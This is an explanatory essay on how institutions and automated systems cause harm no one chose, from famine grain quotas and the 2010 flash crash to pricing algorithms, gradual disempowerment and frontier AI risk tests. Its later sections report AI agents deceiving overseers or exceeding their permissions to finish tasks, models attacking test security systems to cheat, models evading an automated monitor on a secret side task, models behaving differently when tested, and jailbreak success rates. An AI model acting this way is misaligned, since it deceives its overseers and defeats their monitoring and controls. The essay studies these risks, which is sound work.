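In a bad year the country grows 336 tons, which is more than the 300 it needs, and an equal division would give each place 112 tons. But region A, which grows the most, is left with too little because its harvest falls by 50 tons, compared with 34 in region B, while the state takes as much from each region as before.

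The real famine followed this unusual pattern. In the famine years, and only then, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person. The government had exaggerated its harvests at the time, so the researchers estimated them from data such as weather, land area and rural population. They also checked the result without official death rates, by counting how many people born in each county during the famine were still alive in 1990. By a rough calculation, the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

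More than half the deaths therefore had other causes, and the leaders were responsible for several of those causes. The government had banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving to places with more food. A political purge in 1957 removed many of the officials who could have estimated the harvest. A small committee made nearly every decision about grain, and Mao cut its meetings from two a week to six a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine, but the government did not take his warning into account when it procured grain that autumn.

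The years after the famine are also evidence that the rule alone did not cause the deaths. The state kept largely the same procurement policy but took much less, about 10 per cent of the harvest in 1965 compared with almost 30 per cent in 1960. No famine followed, though the country also never had another fall in production as large as the one in 1959. The quotas were dangerous when the state took a great deal and the harvest then fell sharply, and the leaders decided how much to take.

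The state fixed grain quotas to give local officials less reason to lie about the harvest. Officials sometimes reported too little grain, to keep some for themselves or their villages, and sometimes too much, to win promotion. But fixed quotas also meant that the state couldn't use what villagers knew. In 1959, villagers knew the harvest was short months before any statistician did, which fits Hayek's argument that a central planner could not collect local knowledge in time.

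### Twenty minutes in May

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did much less harm, but we know far more about how it happened. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the summary.

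Share prices were already down that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) names as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the main American share index. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, without regard to price or time. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

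The weakness of the 9 per cent rule is that heavy trading doesn't always mean there are many willing buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells about 1,800 in the next. If fast computer traders then pass the same contracts back and forth, trading may double to 40,000, and the program will sell 3,600, even though nobody new wants to own any.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts the fund sold. At 2:41 they began to resell them, and the fund's program sold faster as trading increased. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

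Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The fund's program, which ignored price, kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms' computers had stopped automatically when prices fell, and the people in charge had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about, and a significant number withdrew from the market. For some shares, the only offers left were at absurd prices, which firms had posted just to meet a formal duty to quote, so shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 price. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in the twenty minutes after 2:40 changed hands within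 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down.

*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". The figures support this. The fund's order was about 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in these contracts. By the time prices hit bottom, its program had sold about 35,000 contracts, out of more than 80,000 sold by all investors who were reducing their holdings. Still, someone at the company chose a program that ignored price on a day when the market was already nervous. That rule did the damage because of how other programs reacted to it, and nobody had tested them together.

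### Prices that nobody agreed to raise

Pricing programs may do slower and longer-lasting harm in a similar way. Suppose that two petrol stations face each other across a road. Fuel costs each of them €1.50 a litre, and when their prices match, each sells 1,000 litres a day. At €1.60 each earns €100 a day, and at €1.70 each earns €200. If one cuts its price to €1.69, it takes all the customers and earns

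2,000 × €0.19 = €380

a day until the other responds. If the other takes a whole day to notice and then charges €1.60 for one day in retaliation, the station that cut its price has gained €180 and lost €100. Undercutting pays, so competition should bring prices down. But if a program notices within an hour of a ten-hour day, undercutting gains only €18 and still costs €100. Both stations then do best to stay at €1.70, and motorists pay €200 a day more between them, even though the owners have never spoken.

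Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude on their own. They let simple programs set prices in a simulated market and learn by trial and error. The programs usually ended up charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again, much as in a cartel that punishes cheats. However, the programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this, and few real markets stay the same for that long.

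Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of users, so they inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Stations without a nearby competitor did not increase their profit margins after adopting it. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had helped only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

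Language models may not need long training to set prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models to set prices for long-run profit in a simulated market, and the models soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how much more they charged.

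The leaders in these cases are hard to blame, because they asked only for profit, as business owners always have. It is also hard for a court to act, because competition law mostly bans agreements between sellers, and using a program to track and respond to a competitor's price is arguably not an agreement.

### Would different people have done the same?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives a general account of this kind of harm. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

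Critch's dangerous example is a story in which companies adopt software to do their managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another, too quickly for governments to follow, and use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and governments keep up for longer, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and strict countries have to loosen theirs. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce drives each of them.

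Critch does not call the process an agent because he thinks that would only cause confusion. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, says that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such outcomes better than what particular firms do. So correcting or shutting down one company may not prevent the harm. People may have to reduce the competitive pressure, though Critch thinks it is also worth making each agent care about human survival.

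The stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, since their author chose the endings. They also leave a step unexplained. If each company's software did what its owners wanted, the owners would presumably not want to run out of air, and a company can produce as efficiently as its competitors while still spending the proceeds on people. One possible explanation is that consulting the owners takes time. Each board might tell its software to check with them less often, so as to keep up, while wishing that every company would slow down. The companies would then have failed to reach an agreement, which is common but not inevitable. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced "circuit breakers", which automatically pause trading, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Flash crash' report*.

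Critch's idea suggests asking whether the harm in the older cases would have happened with different people in charge. The harm from tobacco probably would have, given how many executives came and went. The famine is harder to judge. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, including the Soviet Union in 1932 and 1933 and North Korea in the 1990s. Different leaders in similar systems therefore presided over similar disasters. But China's leaders took less grain after 1961 and avoided another famine, so the system left them some choice.

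Markets can also cause starvation, without anyone setting a quota. In Bengal in 1943, people starved partly because rural labourers could not afford to buy food from areas that had a surplus.

### What has held these systems back

Arbital has the fullest account of why companies don't behave like paperclip maximisers. It accepts that some, such as tobacco companies, have treated the outside world psychopathically. But even those companies are made up of people, who might well object to being turned into paperclips. A company rarely pursues an aim that goes against the personal interests of all its directors, employees and shareholders.

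This protects people inside a company better than people outside it. Tobacco executives, for example, could sell cigarettes without smoking them. Refusal is also harder when each person sees only a small part of the whole, or when saying no is dangerous. In 1959 many village leaders handed over grain their own people needed, partly because they trusted the government to replace it and partly because they feared punishment. Refusal made the flash crash worse, because the firms that prudently stopped trading together removed the buyers the market needed.

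Managers also have to consider their own risk of punishment. Arbital gives the example of a company that assassinates the head of a rival. The company would get most of the benefit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. This risk makes a company less single-minded than its stated goal suggests, but only if the law reaches the managers. Kessler's case against the tobacco companies was civil, so it could not send anyone to jail.

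The limit Arbital describes at greatest length is that companies operate among equals. Any company faces other companies, alliances of companies, governments, trading partners and public opinion, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and are as clever. A paperclip maximiser might have no such equals. But the tobacco companies partly avoided this limit by cooperating, since they all wanted smokers to stay calm.

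The Chinese state had left people almost no alternative to its grain system. It had banned private trade, and it was the only buyer of grain and the only source of help if a harvest failed. When the government finally began to respond to the famine in the summer of 1960, it saved lives in part by sometimes ignoring black-market trade in food.

By 2010, computers were already trading futures faster than people could supervise them. In one fourteen-second period they traded 27,000 contracts, too quickly for any official to understand what was happening, let alone stop it. Prices stopped falling because the exchange had set up an automatic pause beforehand. If other institutions speed up in the same way, human supervision will probably have to depend more on limits that people set in advance.

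Finally, institutions need people's work and at least some of their consent. Even the Chinese grain policy was supposed to leave villagers strong enough to farm. It failed to do so, and the state suffered too when the 1960 harvest fell again, partly because the farmers were weak and had eaten the seed. The ruling party also depended on the countryside for political support. It abandoned many of its most extreme policies, sent large amounts of grain to the villages in 1961 and let peasants punish local officials. This dependence limited the famine, but only after tens of millions of people had died, on the middle and higher estimates.

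### What if institutions no longer need people?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this last limit without any sudden takeover. They grant that governments, economies and cultures mostly give people what they want. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary to them. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies serve them to earn that money. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

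If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, that connection breaks. The paper expects the change to come through ordinary competition:

- Companies that keep close human control over decisions will lose business to those that let AI decide faster.
- Investors will prefer AI because copying a program is much easier than training a person.
- People will see less point in learning skills that a machine may soon have, which will make the machines more necessary.

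Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Cultural harm has also been limited because an ideology that killed all its followers would disappear with them. AI systems could remove that limit by continuing to spread an ideology that no longer needed human followers.

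The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. If the economy grows tenfold while the share that goes to people falls from 60 per cent to 6, their total income is unchanged (0.06 × 10 = 0.6). They can buy as many factory goods as before, and probably more if AI makes these cheaper. But the amount of land is fixed, and whoever controls the other 94 per cent of the economy can outbid them for it. This resembles what happened to the labourers in Bengal, who starved although food existed.

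The argument is better as an account of incentives than as a forecast, because institutions sometimes outlast the conditions that created them. Oil states are a rough test, since their governments can pay for much of what they do without taxing ordinary people. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison isn't perfect, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

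*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the objection that laws and institutions will keep people from ending up worse off. It answers that someone has to enforce those laws, and if people no longer have any leverage over AI, they depend on the goodwill of whoever enforces them. Institutions can also protect a weaker party by making conflict cause losses for the stronger one, but this works only while those losses are large compared with what the AI can produce. The paper's model also suggests that the people who control the AI stay safe until it is nearly independent, while the rest of the population depends on its goodwill much earlier. In one version of the model, however, if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's abilities, people can remain safe even if the AI shares their aims only partly.

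*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies called "A-corps" as a way to hold AI agents liable, offers a more practical reply. It considers the worry that such companies would accumulate wealth and speed up disempowerment, and answers that the returns from automated work will have to go somewhere in any case and that much of the remedy is political. This is true but incomplete. A government could tax the returns and distribute them, so that people had money without jobs. But Kulveit and his colleagues doubt that governments will want to do this once they stop needing their citizens, and pointing to politics doesn't answer that doubt.

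*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better at some important jobs, those jobs would still give them wages and some bargaining power. How much they had would depend on how many such jobs there were.

There is little direct evidence yet. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied how people use chatbots and looked for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment. The paper does not treat deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself. It describes the scenario in Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything that happens to one user. It suggests the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well. Someone who lets a chatbot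 write a difficult letter can write the next one herself, so even many such cases would not show that institutions need people any less.

A better test would measure the dependence directly by tracking workers' share of national income, the share of tax that comes from wages, and how often companies let AI make decisions without a person's approval. If the first two fell steadily for several years while the third rose, the argument would look much stronger. Stable shares would count against it, but only while AI remained worse than people at most jobs.

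### Does the good they do count?

The institutions that cause these harms also do an enormous amount of good. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee, which depends on farmers, scientists, hauliers and baristas, most of whom are working for their own benefit. Bureaucracies have similar achievements. Even during the famine, few people in the Chinese countryside died of infectious disease, partly because of the government's earlier public health work. The grain that ended the famine came partly from state reserves built up through the same system of quotas.

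The benefits of something dangerous mostly affect whether the danger is worth accepting, not how large it is. An anaesthetic that could kill a patient is just as dangerous when the operation will save her life. HSE's idea of a tolerable risk depends on the same distinction. Markets may therefore be dangerous and also have made people rich.

But the two are not completely separate. If an institution protects people from one cause of death while exposing them to another, a fair count of the harm has to include the lives it saves. That count should include the grain that fed the cities and the grain reserves, although the reserves came much too late for most of the victims. The cities grew almost no food, so the government could not have just ended procurement in 1959, but it could have taken less from the villages and used its reserves earlier.

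An institution's long record of benefiting people is also some evidence that it will continue to, but the strength of that evidence depends on why it benefited them. If companies have served people well because managers want to, replacing the workforce might change little. But if they did so because they needed workers and customers, the past two centuries are much weaker evidence about an economy that needs neither.

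## Do single AI systems already meet the tests of danger in use?

Single AI systems already meet some tests of danger, but these are mostly tests of what a model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI has placed at least three models at its highest level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. The evidence for OpenAI's judgement is fairly strong, while Anthropic's is largely a precaution. Each company wrote its own test and decided whether its models had met it.

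### What the companies test for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

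- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Security specialists call the flaws in the first condition zero-days, because the software's makers have had no days to fix them.

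Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, mainly concerns how many people could attempt an attack. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, describes it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use previously developed weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons and mainly concerns how bad an attack could be. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, a model reaches CB-2 if it would let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts that such a weapon requires.

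Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development would leave people less time to notice problems. The company checks whether a model could replace its research staff or whether AI has caused a lasting doubling in the pace of its progress.

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" as abilities that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody added protections. It sets alert thresholds somewhat lower, so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches a critical level. In practice, the other two companies' thresholds also describe danger without safeguards, because they specify abilities and leave protections for a separate judgement.

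### What the law tests for

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A computer doing a billion billion calculations a second would need about 116 days to do that many.

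The European Commission can also designate a model below this limit, using the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the size of the model and its training data, how autonomously it works, which tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes the best existing systems because it requires a system to outperform them. The European definition also uses the best existing models as its benchmark, but it includes them, so the most advanced model in the world has high-impact capabilities by definition, even if it is harmless. The European criteria work reasonably well for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but a model that meets them may not be dangerous.

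California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the harm instead. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
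- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is closer to what most people mean by danger, though the law doesn't specify how likely a "material" risk has to be. The definition also covers only harm from a single incident, so an AI product that killed people one at a time, as cigarettes do, would not meet it.

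All these thresholds apply to a model or its developer, not to a group of agents. Even if an evaluator runs a model as several agents during a test, the rating still applies to the model. A developer who thoroughly tests a model on its own could therefore miss something that a thousand agents could do together but no single agent could. Annex XIII comes closest to covering this case because it considers autonomy and access to tools, which matter more when a model runs as many agents.

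### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

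Part of the evidence was Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen some of those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

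OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser test, it ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a file, and in the operating system test, it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

This is good evidence that Astra can break into well-protected software through previously unknown flaws. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the threshold as worded, which requires attacks of every severity on "many" critical systems, because OpenAI describes only one browser, one operating system and V8. OpenAI also writes in its summary that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly weaker claim than no human intervention. OpenAI seems to have applied its test fairly loosely, erring on the side of caution.

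Two more models have reached the same level since then. One is GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and exploiting software flaws and which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as highly severe. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

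The Firefox result is especially useful because another organisation judged the severity. But OpenAI's researchers were using the model as a tool, so neither count shows how much it did alone.

### Attacks on whole networks

A flaw in a browser is usually only the beginning of an attack. To test whether models can go further, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has them attack a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

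The chance of finishing depends strongly on how reliable a model is at each step. If the model succeeded at each of the 32 steps with probability *q*, it would finish with probability *q*³². A model that finishes three times in ten would need a *q* of about 0.963. If *q* rose only to 0.99, the model would finish about 72 per cent of the time. The steps are not equally hard, but the calculation shows why a model can go from never finishing to usually finishing without becoming much better at any single step.

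The simulated network had no active defenders, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. An attacker with a three-in-ten chance per try would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only if the victim didn't notice the earlier attempts. The result is evidence of danger to small, badly protected networks, of which there are many.

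### Critical, but cheap

GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October, also meets the Critical threshold, but OpenAI's own example of a use for it is reading invoices and typing the details into accounting software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users can use it and that developers pay $1 per million input tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and they call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

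OpenAI's rating makes sense only as a statement about the model without its safeguards, because the company is unlikely to sell millions of people something it considers critically dangerous. OpenAI believes the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model, so the danger in use depends on how well they work. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

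Astra's figure is a large improvement, but a persistent user could still get past the model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts behind this figure are not a random sample of what people try, and a successful one still has to get past separate programs that watch for misuse. But a cheap, widely used model gives many more people the chance to try, and the Critical threshold does not depend on how many people can try.

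### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's position on weapons is more cautious than its ratings alone suggest. In the evidence summaries on its online Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It says it gave the CB-1 rating because Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having the CB-1 ability. The summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a similar reason, and adds that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

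The rating has therefore carried over from one model to the next, although no one established that it was right for the first. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work such as summaries, is rated CB-1, and Anthropic used only automated tests when evaluating it for that rating.

The best direct evidence on novices points the other way, although it is old. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic code.

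| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77 | 76 |
| Finished the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The difference in how many finished was far from statistically significant, and the difference in cell growing narrowly missed the usual threshold. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

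Hong and colleagues therefore found no significant benefit from AI, but they could not have detected a moderate one. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 or 14 for a significant difference. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about Opus 5.5, which appeared more than a year after the models in the trial. A model that scores well in written tests could still be of little use to someone who keeps contaminating their samples, so only another trial could settle whether current models help novices more.

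Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, was below the CB-2 threshold, but Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* called this judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could not replace scarce experts, because expert testers found weaknesses it considered decisive. The model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misdescribed the scientific literature because it relied on summaries of papers, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise did not notice. The unnoticed errors are the most convincing support for Anthropic's conclusion, because the people who most need such a model are the least able to catch its mistakes. These errors would hinder a team less if it already had one good specialist.

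### Does "cannot rule out" mean dangerous?

A sceptic can object that "we cannot rule it out" is not a finding of danger, and logically that is correct. Whether a developer can rule out an ability depends on how much it has tested as well as on what the model can do, so a company that ran no tests could rule out nothing. The phrase also covers a wide range of probabilities, since one developer might use it when the chance that a model has the ability is 5 per cent and another when it is 50 per cent.

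The objection applies much better to CB-1 than to Critical. OpenAI's statement of 7 August was only a precaution, but 25 days later, after further testing, the company made it a finding. Anthropic has had longer to confirm its CB-1 rating, across several generations of models, and still describes it as conservative. This is partly because a working attack on a browser is easy to verify on an isolated computer, whereas nobody can ethically let a novice make a real weapon as a test.

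But even a small chance that a model could help someone cause an epidemic is enough to justify filters on requests about weapons, because the filters do little harm compared with an epidemic. It would be a mistake to remove them because nobody has proved that chatbots can already turn terrorists into weapon-makers, or to cite a CB-1 rating as that proof.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Most of the tests so far measure what somebody could do with a model. The research nonprofit METR studied what AI agents might do by themselves inside the companies that build them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

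METR looked for the ability to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question as a detective might:

- Means are the harmful actions that the agents are able to take.
- Motive is whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

This test comes closer to measuring danger in use than any of the capability thresholds because its assessment of opportunity takes the safeguards into account. It also covers a company and its agents at a particular time, whereas most ratings cover one model on the day of its release.

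METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become much more robust within months.

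The word "plausibly" is an important qualification in that verdict, especially for motive. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats on a task doesn't necessarily want to escape, although it might start unauthorised copies of itself if they helped with the task.

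METR was unusually open about the limits of its report. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. The companies could also remove private information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It described the exercise as a pilot not designed to provide "robust accountability", but it stood by its conclusions. These limits seem more likely to make the report too mild than too alarming, since the companies had little reason to remove good news.

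METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk report, but neither review repeated the test across several companies. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Means have therefore probably grown since March, as METR expected.

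The developers' newer tests suggest that this motive may have weakened. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. Anthropic built scenarios to tempt Opus 5.5 to cross the boundaries of its test environment. The model tried to do so in 1.5 per cent of them, and Anthropic rated all these attempts as minor.

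Tests that find no failures can still miss rare ones. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 tests without a lapse (0.97¹⁰⁰). A company that runs millions of agent tasks would care about much lower rates. Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this may happen more often than the company believes.

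Anthropic also tested whether its models could carry out a secret side task without an automated monitor catching them. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's written reasoning. When the monitor couldn't read the reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test, and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time. Much of the present safety of these systems therefore depends on their reasoning in words that a monitor can read. Anthropic rated the risk from unintended behaviour by its models as "very low" in July, but raised the rating to "low" in August because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

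### Companies that judge themselves

The other serious objection is that developers set their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. A company that could lose months of sales by admitting that a model is dangerous has an incentive to conclude that it isn't.

Whether a model meets Anthropic's CB-2 threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert support. In 2026 Anthropic changed it to require that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, and called the change a clarification. The new threshold is harder to meet, because helping experts is easier than replacing them. A model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced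 attackers, seems much closer to the old wording than to the new one. The new wording may well be a better description of what Anthropic feared all along, and it is certainly easier to test, but it would be easier to trust if someone other than Anthropic had chosen it.

The threshold for AI research has had a stricter outside check, from METR. In September Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 did not cross this threshold, and that METR's own testing was consistent with that conclusion. Anthropic had seen no lasting doubling in the pace of its progress due to AI. The model also scored 55.8 per cent on a test made from real engineering problems, while Anthropic would expect about 85 per cent from a model that could replace its researchers.

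METR then got much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR is right about the July models, the stronger ones that followed are even more likely to have crossed it.

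In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration." By thezvi's summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

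Whether this amounts to a doubling "due to AI" depends on how much the pace rose and how much of the increase AI caused. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.6, short of a doubling. If the new pace is 3, the top of METR's range, the same share gives 1 + (0.6 × 2) = 2.2, more than a doubling. The evidence is compatible with both answers, so "plausible" seems fair. An early warning is meant to come before the danger, so Anthropic could have crossed the line while the risk was still low.

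The episode supports the objection in part, since an outsider with good access was less sure of the company's answer than the company was. It also shows that the problem has a remedy, but the terms of access matter a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on Anthropic's internal report alone, and the company could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could remove private information, but METR could say publicly that it had done so. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed material from the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, which is what a reader would most want to know.

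David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety report on Astra, resigned in the autumn. In an essay that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough", and that the debate has to go deeper than particular rules or new laws and deal with the companies' culture. Robinson was well placed to judge, but in the quoted part of his essay he does not say that OpenAI rated Astra wrongly.

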